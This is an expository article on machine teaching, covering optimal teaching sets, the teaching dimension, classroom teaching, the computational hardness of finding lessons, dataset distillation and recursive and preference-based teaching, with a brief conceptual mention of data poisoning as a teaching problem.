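# Machine teaching: choosing the examples a learner learns from

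## What machine teaching is, and why a teacher can beat random samples

Machine teaching is the problem of designing training data for a learner when the teacher already knows what the learner should learn. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defined it as finding "an optimal training set given a machine learning algorithm and a target model". The *target* is what the learner should acquire, such as a rule for sorting rocks or a statistical model. The *learner* is the program or person that turns examples into such a rule or model, and the *teaching set* is the examples the teacher picks. Ordinary machine learning goes the other way, from collected data to a model that nobody knows yet.

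*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) begins with the standard illustration, in which a learner must find a single number, a threshold θ\* between 0 and 1. Every point below θ\* is labeled 0, every point at or above it is labeled 1, and the labels contain no mistakes. The learner's error is the distance between its threshold and θ\*, and the task is to reduce that error to 0.001.

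Assume the learner is *consistent*, meaning it keeps only the hypotheses that agree with every example so far. These hypotheses are its *version space*. For a threshold, the version space is the gap between the highest point labelled 0 and the lowest point labelled 1. The true threshold and the learner's guess both lie in that gap, so the number of labelled points the learner needs is the number it takes to make the gap small.

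In *passive learning* the points are drawn at random, here uniformly over the interval. With n points, the nearest one on each side of θ\* is about 1/n away on average, so an average distance of 0.001 takes about 1,000 points. Being 95 percent sure that every consistent learner is within 0.001 of θ\* takes more, since at least one point must land within that distance on each side. Each side is empty with probability 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is empty is at most twice that, which falls to 0.05 at about n = 3,700. The figure of 1,000 is therefore the right order of magnitude, which is close enough for this comparison.

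In *active learning* the learner chooses which points to have labelled. A sensible learner starts with 0.5, because either answer rules out half the interval, and then picks the middle of whichever half remains. After k questions the gap is 2⁻ᵏ. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten questions are enough.

A teacher who knows θ\* needs two examples. If θ\* = 0.3, the teacher shows 0.299 with the label 0 and 0.301 with the label 1, and every threshold that agrees with both lies within 0.001 of the truth. One example is not enough, because 0.301 alone leaves open every threshold from 0 up to 0.301. If the tolerance is one in a million, random sampling needs about a million points and active learning needs 20, but the teacher still needs two, at 0.299999 and 0.300001. In the slides for the 2015 talk, Zhu writes that passive learning "waits", active learning "explores" and teaching "guides".

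### Where the advantage comes from

A learner that asks its own questions doesn't know the answers in advance, which limits how much information it can expect from each one. If a fraction m of the remaining hypotheses predict the label 1, the answer gives −log₂ m bits of information with probability m and −log₂(1 − m) bits otherwise, as Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) calculate in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*. The average is at most one bit, and reaches one bit only when the question splits the hypotheses in half, so a learner that asks questions can't do better than binary search.

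The ceiling does not apply to a teacher, who knows the answer and can pick a point whose label rules out far more than half of the remaining interval. With θ\* = 0.3, the label of 0.301 removes about 70 percent of the interval, providing 1.7 bits of information. The label of 0.299 then removes more than 99 percent of what remains, providing another 7.2 bits. A questioner would need nine halvings to narrow the interval as much as these two examples do.

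A teacher's advantage can be much smaller than in the threshold example. Mirenzi and Admoni also simulated a learner that had to work out how much weight a reward puts on each of 10 to 30 features, from comparisons between pairs of options. When the learner chose the pairs, it needed about 1.6 rounds per feature to reach a fixed level of agreement with the true reward. When a teacher who knew the reward chose them, it needed about 0.8. That halves the number of rounds, whereas two examples are enough for the threshold at any precision. With so many dimensions, a handful of comparisons can't narrow down the target in every direction, so the number a teacher needs also grows with the number of features. The simulated teacher also always knew exactly what the learner had learned so far. When four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, the learner needed about 1.1 rounds per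 feature.

A teacher who can't invent points can still do well by choosing from a random sample. Zhu (2018), in *Machine Teaching and its Applications*, considers a learner that runs a support vector machine (SVM), which in one dimension puts its threshold midway between the closest pair of points with opposite labels. When the learner trains on n random points, the distance from its threshold to the target θ\* is on the order of 1/n. If a teacher instead gives it only two of those points, the pair from opposite sides whose midpoint is closest to θ\*, the error drops to the order of 1/n². This works because there are many pairs to choose from. If 1,000 points split evenly between the two sides, they form 250,000 such pairs, and at least one midpoint is likely to be very near θ\*.

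This trick works only because the teacher knows how the learner picks its threshold. The best pair may lie far apart, and a learner that was only required to be consistent with the examples could pick any threshold between the two points.

### Why teach a target that one already knows

A teacher who knows θ\* often cannot give it to the learner directly. Zhu, Singla and colleagues give the example of a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She knows the correct boundaries but cannot copy them into the students' minds, so she chooses which rocks to show them. How well she chooses depends on how well she understands the way students generalise from samples.

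A program, unlike a student, can be given parameters directly, but only by someone who can write them down. Their second case is a person who wants to automate the extraction of some kind of information from web documents. This person can recognise the right passages every time and point to highly representative ones, but does not know what weights or rules a program would need. Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) observe in *Machine Teaching* that anyone who labels data is in the same position. People do not know which program runs in their heads when they judge an example, and if they did, they would write that program instead of using machine learning.

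An attacker may also know precisely which parameters would be useful but be unable to change the model directly. For example, a spam filter might keep adjusting its threshold as legitimate mail changes. Someone who knows the adjustment rule can send it emails designed to move the threshold until certain spam gets through. In machine teaching terms, the attacker is the teacher and the filter is the student. This is usually called *data poisoning*, and mathematically it differs from the geologist's lesson mainly in whose interest the target serves.

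The last reason to study teaching is that it gives a lower bound on how many questions a learner must ask when there is no teacher. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) gives a short proof. Suppose a learner has asked for the labels of some points and has identified the target exactly. Those labelled points must rule out every other hypothesis, or the learner could not be certain. A teacher could have presented the same points, so they form a teaching set, and there must be at least as many of them as in the target's smallest teaching set. The number of examples needed to teach the hardest target in a class is therefore a lower bound on the number of questions any strategy needs in the worst case. This bound can be well below the number of questions actually needed. In the threshold problem, where the same reasoning carries over to approximate answers, the bound is two,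 while the best questioner needs about ten. The bound is still useful where teaching takes many examples, because it shows that every questioning strategy will need many questions too. Conversely, the number of questions that any method needs to identify a target is an upper bound on the number of examples a teacher needs.

### The learner as a decoder

Zhu, Singla and colleagues suggest thinking of machine teaching as communication. The teacher is the encoder. Its message is the target θ\*, but it may send only training data. The learning algorithm A is a fixed decoder that turns any dataset D into a model A(D). The datasets that decode to θ\* are its code words, and the teacher looks for the one that takes the least effort to teach, usually the smallest. This is an optimisation problem with the learner's own training nested inside it.

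The decoder matters more than one might expect. Suppose the target is a straight line through the origin, y = θ\*x, with slope θ\* = 1. One point on the line, say x = 1 and y = 1, seems enough to teach it. For ordinary least squares it is enough, since that algorithm picks the line that fits the data best. Ridge regression fits the data too, but adds a penalty on large slopes whose strength is a number λ. From a single example (x, y) it computes the slope

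θ̂ = xy / (x² + λ).

With λ = 1, the learner decodes the point (1, 1), which lies on the target line, as a slope of ½. To get a slope of 1, the teacher must send (1, 2), which does not lie on the line. In general, the teacher has to raise y by λθ\*/x above its true value to cancel the shrinkage. Least squares would decode the same point (1, 2) as a slope of 2, and ridge regression with λ = 2 would decode it as ⅔, so a teaching set is good or bad only relative to a learner. The best teaching set for a given algorithm may also contain a false label, which is harmless when the learner is a regression but may not be when the learner is a child.

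If teaching is treated as a code, the teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing beforehand that, say, the seventh example stands for the seventh hypothesis. One example would then be enough to teach any hypothesis, and its label wouldn't matter. Goldman and Kearns call this collusion. They rule it out by requiring a teaching set to lead *every* consistent learner to the target, so a private agreement can't help. The ridge example has a weaker safeguard, which is that the learner uses a standard algorithm nobody designed with this teacher in mind.

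The coding view also makes it less surprising that two examples are enough, because the teacher has to write them with more digits as the allowed error shrinks. An error of 0.001 requires three decimal places, and an error of one in a million requires six. The teacher saves labelled examples, which are the right thing to count if examples cost money or try a student's patience.

A teacher can also teach things other than classifiers, and can choose the order of the examples. In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the learner sees demonstrations of behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour serves. A teacher can choose demonstrations that make the inference easy, and in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) the teacher also chooses the environments in which the learner receives feedback. *Curriculum learning* presents training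 examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. For the threshold, a curriculum would start with clear cases near 0 and 1 and work inwards, whereas the two-point teaching set uses only examples close to the boundary.

### A short history

Machine teaching began as a branch of learning theory. In *Teachability in Computational Learning*, Shinohara and Miyano (1990; journal version 1991) asked when a teacher can make all consistent learners identify a concept from a number of examples that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. They called such a set of examples a key.

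Their first result was that teachers are "in some sense" worthless if one counts only examples and ignores polynomial differences, because the classes that can be learned from selected examples can also be learned from random ones. The proof favors the teacher by letting teacher and learner share a code. But ignoring polynomial differences hides the difference between needing 1,000 examples and needing 2. Selected examples can also save computing time. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, Shinohara and Miyano found a class of concepts that no algorithm can learn in reasonable time from random examples, but that a learner can decode quickly from chosen ones. Teaching can be harder than learning from random examples when a lesson must work for every consistent learner, since some classes are learnable from random examples but have no small keys.

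Goldman and Kearns reached the same framework independently, presenting it at a conference in 1991 and in a journal article in 1995. They introduced the *teaching dimension*, which is the number of examples that is enough to single out any concept in a class when each concept gets its own smallest teaching set. They specified that their teacher does not know which algorithm the learner runs, and contrasted this with work by Salzberg, Delcher, Heath and Kasif, whose teacher prepares the shortest lesson for a learner that uses the nearest neighbour algorithm.

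Zhu's 2015 paper took the second approach, in which the teacher knows the learning algorithm and exploits it, as in the ridge example. The learner may be a person, for whom the teacher has only a rough cognitive model. The paper called machine teaching an inverse problem to machine learning and proposed it as a way to improve education. The 2018 overview brought work on classroom teaching, data poisoning, robots and the older theory into one framework, which sorts problems by features such as who teaches whom and how much the teacher knows about the student. In this framework, the classical theory is the special case where the learner reports its whole version space and the teacher must shrink it to a single concept.

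### The other "machine teaching"

Simard and colleagues at Microsoft Research use "machine teaching" to mean something else. They define machine teaching research as research that makes the teacher "more productive at building machine learning models", and their teacher is always a person, typically a subject expert who knows no machine learning. Building a model normally takes specialists, who are scarce, so the group wants as many people to be able to teach machines as can write software, which it estimates to be tens of millions.

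The two programmes differ on what a teacher should know. Zhu's teacher works with the details of the learning algorithm, while Simard and colleagues want to hide them. They compare learning algorithms to compilers because the algorithms turn what the teacher has expressed into a working model, and they want one algorithm to be replaceable by another without any change in how the person teaches. They accept some loss of performance for this, much as programmers do when they use a high-level language. Besides choosing examples, their teacher can supply features, specify relations between labels, and split a hard concept into easier ones.

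They do not assume a fixed target either. In one of their examples, someone building a classifier for web pages about gardening first counts botanical gardens as gardening and later decides against it. A teaching set computed for the first version of the concept would then be optimal for the wrong concept. This is a fair objection to the mathematical version, which assumes a fixed θ\*.

Both senses are still in use. Ramos, Meek and colleagues, in *Interactive machine teaching*, continue the Microsoft line of work, in which a person teaches the machine over repeated rounds. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how models learn from people's corrections, uses the narrower sense, in which the teacher selects supervision "with a learner in mind".

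Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, combined machine teaching with active learning. They analysed a setting in which a person sometimes chooses which items to label and sometimes labels items that the computer has chosen. Using the teaching dimension for the first case and active learning for the second, they showed that the mixture needs fewer labels than either alone, whether the person teaches well or badly.

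## Stating and solving a teaching problem

Zhu and colleagues state the teacher's task as one optimisation problem with another inside it. The teacher chooses a dataset D to minimise

TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D).

The *teaching risk* is how far the trained model θ̂ falls short of what the teacher wants. The *teaching cost* is the effort it takes to prepare, deliver or absorb D, and the number η sets the relative weight of the two. The inner problem is the learner's training. Most learning algorithms find θ̂ by minimising something, typically the error on D plus a penalty on large parameters. The teacher controls only D, so to judge a candidate dataset it must work out which model the learner would get from it.

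*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) gives an example in which the cost term greatly changes the best lesson. The target is a three-sided die whose sides come up with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the teacher picks the rolls that the learner sees. The learner starts with a prior belief and updates it by Bayes' rule. Its prior is badly wrong, roughly as if it had already seen six rolls of the first side, three of the second and one of the third. When rolls have no cost, the best lesson is to show enough rolls to outweigh the prior. The solver chose 3,215, and would have added more if it had not reached its computing limit. With a cost of 0.3 per roll, it chose only ten, with none of the first side, two of the second and eight of the third.

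Those ten rolls also have to offset the learner's prior, so they differ from the one, three and six that the die's probabilities would suggest. The learner still ends up giving the three sides probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45, which are some way from the true values. The teacher stops there because the improvement from another roll would not justify the extra effort.

Two other versions of the problem replace η with a hard limit. In the first, the teacher minimizes the teaching cost while bringing the risk below a tolerance ε, and in the second, it minimizes the risk while keeping the teaching cost within a limit B. In the threshold problem with a target of 0.3, the first version requires two examples, while a teacher limited to one example cannot get the worst-case error below 0.3. The classical teaching dimension belongs to the first version, with the number of examples as the teaching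 cost.

### Choices that define the problem

The teacher first has to decide what counts as reaching the target. A linear classifier labels a point x by the sign of θ·x, so θ and 2θ classify everything identically. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) therefore separates teaching the exact parameters from teaching only the decision boundary, which can take far fewer examples. A teacher who can recognise right answers but can't write down a target θ\* can still pose the problem by defining the teaching risk as the trained model's error on a test set.

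The next choice is how to measure the effort a lesson takes. The usual measure is the number of examples, but Zhu gives cases where this leads to bad lessons. The two-point lesson for a threshold works best when the points are extremely close together, but a child or a robot with poor eyesight may not be able to tell them apart. If the effort is instead c divided by the distance between the points, the best distance is exactly c, and the teacher accepts a less precise threshold so that the learner can tell the points apart.

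The effort of teaching can also make it best not to teach. In another of Zhu's cases, the learner must decide which of two bell curves its data come from. One is centred at −¼ and the other at +¼, and each has variance ½. The target is the left-hand curve. More extreme negative numbers are stronger evidence for it, so Zhu limits examples to the range from −d to d. The best lesson is −d repeated (1/d)·ln(d/c − 1) times, rounded to a whole number, where c is the effort per example. With d = 1 and c = 0.1, that means two copies. If c is more than half of d, the formula gives a negative number, and the teacher should give no examples.

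A teaching problem also depends on which examples the teacher can use. In *synthetic* teaching it can construct any input, while in *pool-based* teaching it must choose from a fixed collection, such as real photographs or documents. An optimal synthetic image may look like nonsense to a person, so a pool is often the only sensible option for human students. A teacher can also combine the two approaches, for instance by cropping or rotating real photographs.

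A teacher who is free to choose inputs may still have to label them truthfully, which can greatly increase the number of examples needed. Take the ridge regression learner described earlier, with target slope 1 and λ = 1. If inputs cannot exceed 1, the best truthfully labelled example is (1, 1), and n copies of it give a slope of n/(n + 1). Getting within 0.001 of the target therefore takes 999 copies, whereas a single falsely labelled example, (1, 2), gives a slope of exactly 1. Zhu and colleagues note that false labels may raise ethical questions in education.

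### Three problems with exact answers

For some learners the inner problem is simple enough that the teacher can solve the outer one on paper.

A hard-margin SVM finds, among all the flat boundaries that separate two classes, the one farthest from the nearest points. When it is trained on only one point from each class, that boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them. A teacher can therefore teach any flat boundary, in any number of dimensions, with two examples. The teacher picks a point on the boundary and places one example from each class on opposite sides of it, at equal distances along the perpendicular. In the plane, (1, 1) with a positive label and (−1, −1) with a negative label teach the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.

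These two examples would not teach the target boundary to a learner that picks any line consistent with them. The vertical line x₁ = 0 also separates (1, 1) from (−1, −1), as do infinitely many others, and no finite set of examples would rule them all out. An SVM rules them out without further examples because it returns the line with the widest margin.

The soft-margin SVM, which is the version people normally use, trades the margin against violations of it. Two points still teach it the boundary, but the exact parameters can take many more. Liu and Zhu prove this with a short argument, which is simplest for an SVM whose boundary passes through the origin. At the learner's solution θ\*, the pull of the penalty towards zero must balance the push of the examples:

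λθ\* = g₁y₁x₁ + … + gₙyₙxₙ.

Each y is +1 or −1, and each weight g lies between 0 and 1. An example's weight drops to zero once y(x·θ\*) exceeds 1, meaning that the learner already classifies it correctly by more than the required margin. Taking the inner product of both sides with θ\* turns the left side into λ‖θ\*‖² and each term on the right into a number no greater than 1. The lesson must therefore contain at least λ‖θ\*‖² examples, and Liu and Zhu construct one of exactly this size, rounded up. If λ = 1 and ‖θ\*‖² = 50, the lesson needs 50 examples, which can all be copies of the same point. Logistic regression needs about 3.6 times as many, or 180, because each example can contribute at most about 0.28 instead of 1.

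Ridge regression has no such ceiling. Its squared error grows without limit as the label moves away from the prediction, so a single example can have as much influence as the teacher likes. One point with a shifted label, such as (1, 2) for a slope of 1, is therefore enough. Liu and Zhu extend this to any number of dimensions for a model without an offset. The teacher chooses an x in the direction of θ\*; if x = θ\*, the label is y = λ + ‖θ\*‖². The penalty removes any slope in directions the example doesn't cover, and the label sets the length of the learned vector. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so it needs at least d examples in d dimensions.

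The third problem is to teach a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, in d dimensions to a learner that computes the mean and covariance of its data. The covariance describes the spread in every direction. The deviations of n points from their mean add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. A spread in all d directions therefore takes at least d + 1 points, and d + 1 are enough. In one dimension, the teacher places one point σ/√2 from the mean on each side, where σ is the target's standard deviation. In two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, it uses an equilateral triangle whose corners lie 1.15 from the centre. In three dimensions, the points form a tetrahedron. If the target is stretched in some direction, the teacher stretches the figure to match.

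A Bayesian learner's prior shifts the best lesson. Zhu considers a three-dimensional target centred at the origin and a learner whose prior puts the centre at (1, 1, 1), with the weight of one observation. The best lesson is again a tetrahedron, but it is centred at (−¼, −¼, −¼) so that the four points and the prior together average to zero. On Zhu's combined measure of risk and teaching effort, where lower is better, this lesson scores 1.69. In 100,000 simulations, lessons of four random draws from the true distribution averaged 9.06, and the best scored 1.99.

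These lessons don't look like representative samples. They have repeated points, false labels or an off-centre mean because the teacher chooses them to produce the right model in one particular learner.

### One lesson for many learners

A lecturer has to give the same lesson to a whole class. Zhu and colleagues offer two ways to score it. The worst-case version minimises the largest teaching risk in the class:

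max over learners i of TeachingRisk(θ̂ᵢ) + η · TeachingCost(D).

The average version replaces the maximum with a weighted sum, Σ f(i) · TeachingRisk(θ̂ᵢ), where f(i) is the share of learners of type i.

A teacher who gives different learners the same examples usually cannot reach zero risk, even if the teacher knows every learner perfectly. *No Learner Left Behind* (Zhu, Liu and Lopes) shows this with two ridge regression learners that differ only in λ. Each learner's slope is p/(λ + s), where p = Σxy and s = Σx² are the same for both. For both to learn the target slope θ\*, p would have to equal θ\*(λ + s) for two different values of λ, which is impossible unless θ\* is zero.

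Suppose the target slope is 1, the two learners have λ = 1 and λ = 2, and the lesson is a single example at x = 1. A label of 2 gives only the first learner the target slope. A teacher who minimises the worst-case error chooses 2.4, which gives slopes of 1.2 and 0.8, so both learners are off by 0.2. A teacher who minimises the average squared error chooses about 2.31, which gives slopes of about 1.15 and 0.77. This lowers the average slightly but leaves the second learner, which was harder to move, further from the target.

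The two learners move closer together as examples are added, because the penalty matters less. If inputs can be no larger than 1, it takes 49 examples to get both learners within 0.01 of the target. This number depends on the gap between the smallest and largest λ in the class, not on how many learners there are. Adding a hundred learners with λ between 1 and 2 would not increase it.

Dividing a class into groups can reduce the total number of examples a teacher needs. *No Learner Left Behind* considers a class of Bayesian learners who must estimate an average and who start from different guesses. Suppose the guesses are spread evenly over a range of 10, the teacher wants every learner within 0.5 of the truth, and each learner gives its initial guess as much weight as four observations. Teaching everyone together takes 36 examples. If the teacher instead forms eight groups of learners with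 similar guesses, each group needs only one example, for a total of eight. Splitting further would add examples, since every group needs at least one, so fully individual teaching is not the best choice here. This comparison counts only examples, and if the teacher also had to pay for a room for each group, fewer groups might be better.

*Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2018) studies learners that update after every example. It proves that a teacher with full knowledge of how each student learns can bring N students within ε of a d-dimensional target using on the order of min(d, N) · log(1/ε) examples. Adding students beyond d does not raise this bound. In the paper's experiments, dividing the class into groups of similar students gave a good balance between the students' workload and the teacher's.

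### Why the general problem is hard

Most teaching problems have no simple formula. Suppose the learner is consistent and has a finite list of hypotheses. Each example rules out the wrong hypotheses that disagree with its label, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out every wrong hypothesis. This is the *set cover* problem, in which one must find the fewest sets in a collection that together include every element. Goldman and Kearns showed that the two problems are equivalent.

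Set cover is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. It also arises in quite different settings. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) is about teaching people when to trust a computer's prediction. In its model, an example teaches a person how to treat similar cases, so the teacher must find the fewest examples whose neighbourhoods cover all the cases. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) finds set cover in a problem of teaching by demonstration. Zhu and colleagues add that some simple teaching problems contain the subset-sum problem, finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. A teacher choosing examples from a pool can face this problem when the learner's model depends on a sum over its examples.

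This is consistent with the two-point and one-point lessons, because those teachers can invent any input and know exactly how the learner chooses among the remaining hypotheses. The difficulty arises when the teacher has to search through combinations.

### Methods for finding a lesson

The simplest method for set cover is greedy. The teacher picks the example that rules out the most wrong hypotheses, then the one that rules out the most of those left, and so on. This can use more examples than necessary. Suppose there are six wrong hypotheses, and one example rules out numbers 1 to 3, a second rules out 4 to 6, and a third rules out 2 to 5. The greedy teacher picks the third example first, because it rules out four hypotheses, and then needs the other two examples to rule out 1 and 6, although those two alone would have been enough.

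The number of examples greedy selection uses exceeds the minimum by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the most hypotheses any one example can remove. If the teacher has a fixed budget instead, greedy selection removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, as many hypotheses as the best lesson of that size. The budget guarantee holds for any objective that never falls as examples are added and that has diminishing returns, or *submodularity*, meaning that an example adds less the more examples the learner has already seen.

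Human learners are forgetful and inconsistent, and their expected error need not be submodular. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, address this problem for crowd workers who label images. Their model worker holds one hypothesis at a time and keeps it as long as it fits the examples. After a mistake, the worker switches at random to another hypothesis, and is more likely to choose one that fitted the earlier examples well. Computing the worker's expected error involves weighting each hypothesis and dividing by the total weight, which changes with every example. Singla and colleagues drop the division, which gives a submodular substitute that the teacher can maximise greedily. They show that a high enough value of this substitute guarantees a low true error.

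In exchange, the guarantee is looser. Suppose 1 percent of workers start with the right hypothesis and the teacher will accept an error of 10 percent. By the theorem, the greedy lesson is at most about seven times as long as the shortest lesson that achieves an error of 0.05 percent, a much stricter standard. This limits how long the greedy lesson can be, but it doesn't show that the lesson is close to the shortest possible.

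Zhu's 2013 method works for Bayesian learners that retain only certain totals from their data, such as the sum of the numbers and the sum of their squares. The teacher first finds the best totals and number of examples, without requiring that number to be whole. With a suitable cost function, this is a convex problem, which computers solve reliably. The teacher then looks for actual examples with those totals. For instance, 0, 1 and 2 are three numbers with a sum of 3 and a sum of squares of 5. This second step can stop at an imperfect answer, so the method is approximate.

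A teacher with a pool of examples can also use a general-purpose solver. Ma, Nowak and colleagues (2018), in *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset*, give each example a variable that is 1 if the teacher uses it and 0 if not. They replace the learner's training with the condition that the slope of its training objective is zero, which holds when training is finished. This turns the nested problem into a single one with whole-number choices and nonlinear equations. For logistic regression in two dimensions, a public solver took about a third of a second with a pool of 16 examples and 23 minutes with 1,024.

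Their paper mainly showed that a teacher can help several learners just by discarding data. One is the one-dimensional SVM described earlier, which does better with the best pair of points than with all of them. Another estimates the centre of a bell curve by averaging its data. With 100 numbers drawn at random from a curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average is typically off by about 0.1. If the teacher passes on only the number closest to the true centre, the error is around 0.01, and with the best pair it falls to a few ten-thousandths.

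For logistic regression with 32 examples in two dimensions, the solver's subset cut the median error to 0.3 percent of the full set's error, but in 32 dimensions it cut the error only to 82 percent. Some learners gain nothing from using a subset. For example, if the data lie between 0 and an unknown maximum, and the learner estimates that maximum as the largest number it has seen, discarding data can only lower an estimate that is already too low.

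When the examples are adjustable numbers, the teacher can use gradients. It calculates how a small change in an example would change the trained model and moves the example in the direction that helps. For the ridge learner with λ = 1, the example (1, 1) gives a slope of 0.5, and every 0.1 added to the label adds 0.05 to the slope, so the teacher keeps raising the label until it reaches 2, which gives a slope of 1. According to the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), researchers have used the two-level problem in this general form to design data poisoning attacks on SVMs and on linear and logistic regression. The survey describes computing optimal training sets as an open problem in general, and as especially hard when no formula links the data to the trained model.

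### Dataset distillation

Neural networks are the main case without such a formula. *Dataset distillation* is the search for a small synthetic training set that trains a network to about the same accuracy as a much larger real one would. In machine teaching terms, the teacher has a fixed budget, perhaps ten images per class, and can invent the examples. The teaching risk is the trained network's error on real data, so nobody has to specify target parameters.

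For ridge regression without an offset, the one-point lesson solves this problem. If training on a million real examples gives the parameters θ̂, then training the same algorithm on the single example x = θ̂ with the label λ + ‖θ̂‖² also gives exactly θ̂. An algorithm with a different λ gets different parameters from that example, which illustrates why data distilled for one network may work less well for another.

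When the learner is a neural network, the teacher treats every pixel of the synthetic images as an adjustable number. The direct method is to train the network on the synthetic images, measure its error on real ones, and trace the gradient back through all the training steps to the pixels. This takes a lot of memory and computing time. Other methods need less of both because they skip the full training run and adjust the synthetic images until they produce gradients or internal features similar to those of the real data.

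*Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (Cao and Tsang, 2021) uses a related idea to select real examples, repeatedly halving the dataset while keeping its distribution close to the original's. The method doesn't need to know the learner's parameters, so it suits a learner that the teacher can't inspect. But it can't use techniques that depend on those parameters, like the shifted label in ridge regression.

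A distilled dataset and an optimal lesson may both be tiny, but they are made from different information. Distillation starts with a dataset and compresses what it contains. The teacher in Ma and colleagues' paper knows the target, so it can pick a subset that teaches better than the full dataset. Ma and colleagues point out that earlier methods for shrinking datasets lack this knowledge and so can't match such a teacher.

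## How many examples a teacher needs

Most of the lessons so far exploit one particular algorithm. The classical theory deals with how many examples a teacher needs when it knows only that the learner is consistent. A *concept* is a rule that labels every point 0 or 1, and a *concept class* is the set of concepts the learner considers possible. The *teaching dimension* (TD) is the size of the smallest teaching set for the hardest concept in the class.

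Suppose a panel has n switches, at most one of which is faulty. There are n + 1 concepts, one for each possible faulty switch and one for no fault. If switch 3 is faulty, one example is enough, switch 3 with the label 1 for "faulty". If nothing is faulty, the teacher must show that all n switches work, because any switch left out could be faulty. The teaching dimension is therefore n. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, use this class to argue that judging a class by its hardest concept is often too strict, since a very simple class gets the worst possible score.

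Learning from random examples depends instead on the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For the panel it is 1. A single switch can be working or faulty, but no concept makes two switches faulty, so no pair of switches can show all four patterns. To get an error below ε, a learner needs on the order of d/ε random examples, where d is the VC dimension. Since d stays at 1 as the panel grows, the size of the panel hardly matters.

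A teacher needs n examples, while the number of random examples needed doesn't depend on n, because a learner with random examples only has to be approximately right. Overlooking one faulty switch in a million is a tiny error, so that learner is allowed to make it, but the teacher has to rule it out.

The teaching dimension can also be much smaller than the VC dimension. For example, there are 1,024 ways of labelling ten points with 0 or 1, and if each labelling is a concept, the VC dimension is 10. If we then add an extra point for each concept, which only that concept labels 1, the VC dimension is still 10, but the teacher can identify any concept with one example, its extra point. Goldman and Kearns showed that either dimension can be arbitrarily larger than the other.

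An infinite class may have no finite teaching set. Moran and colleagues give the example of thresholds on the rational numbers, a class with VC dimension 1. Other thresholds always fit in the gap between the teacher's examples, however close those examples are to the true threshold. Two examples were enough in the earlier threshold problem only because it allowed a small error. The rest of this section is about finite classes unless otherwise stated.

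### Conventions and codes

The panel of switches is hard to teach when the learner only rules out concepts that contradict the examples, because such a learner concludes nothing from what the teacher leaves out. If the learner instead assumes that a teacher who knew of a faulty switch would have pointed to it, the teacher can convey that no switch is faulty by showing no examples. No concept then needs more than one example.

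This saves n − 1 examples in the worst case, but the examples no longer prove the answer by themselves. The learner also relies on a convention, and some conventions are secret codes, which are the collusion described earlier. Suppose there are four switches, and the teacher and learner agree that "switch 2 works" means switch 1 is faulty, "switch 3 works" means switch 2 is faulty, and so on around the panel. Every label is true and one example is enough to teach any fault, but the fact that switch 2 works is no evidence against switch 1 in particular. A theory of teaching that allowed this would measure how well the teacher and learner can encode messages rather than how hard the concepts are.

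Goldman and Mathias proposed the usual test for such collusion in the 1990s. Once a learner has settled on a concept, further examples that agree with that concept must not change its answer. The four-switch code fails this test because the same two examples would have to lead to two different answers. A learner that first sees "switch 2 works" concludes that switch 1 is faulty, and it must keep that answer after seeing "switch 4 works", which is consistent with it. But a learner that first sees "switch 4 works" concludes that switch 3 is faulty, and it must keep that answer after seeing "switch 2 works", which is also consistent.

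The convention about silence passes the test because a learner that has seen nothing believes there is no fault, and it keeps this belief as long as every switch it sees works.

The test guarantees that extra truthful examples can never mislead the learner, but it doesn't exclude every odd convention. For example, if exactly one of three switches is faulty, the same code passes, because any two of its messages together identify the faulty switch.

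### Recursive, preference-based and non-clashing teaching

In *recursive teaching*, which Zilles and colleagues introduced, the teacher and learner sort the class into layers. The first layer contains the concepts with the smallest teaching sets. They remove these concepts, recalculate the smallest teaching sets for those that remain, and repeat the process until the class is empty. The *recursive teaching dimension* (RTD) is the largest number of examples needed at any layer. For the panel, the first layer contains the n possible faults, with one example each. This leaves only the concept with no fault, which needs no examples because it has no rivals, so the RTD is 1.

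Doliwa, Fan and colleagues (2014), in *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression*, give an equivalent formula:

RTD(C) = max over subclasses C′ of C of TDmin(C′),

where TDmin(C′) is the size of the smallest teaching set for the easiest concept in C′. To show that a class has a high RTD, it is therefore enough to find a group of concepts within it that are all hard to tell apart. If a class contains all 2ᵐ labellings of m points, every concept needs m examples, because changing the label of any point the teacher leaves out gives another concept in the class. Its RTD is m.

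In *preference-based teaching*, the learner ranks the concepts and picks its favourite among those that fit the examples, so the teacher doesn't have to rule out concepts ranked below the target. On the panel, a learner that prefers "no fault" needs at most one example, as before. Simon (2025), in *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs*, notes that for a finite class, the best ranking always gives the same number as recursive teaching. The layers from recursive teaching become a ranking if the learner prefers concepts from later layers.

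Rankings are often easier to think about than layers. Suppose the concepts are boxes on a three-dimensional grid of points. A classical teacher typically needs eight examples to teach a box: two opposite corners to show how far it extends, and a point just outside each of the six faces to show where it stops. If the learner prefers the smallest box that fits the examples, the two corners are enough. They are also enough in a hundred dimensions, where the VC dimension of boxes is 200.

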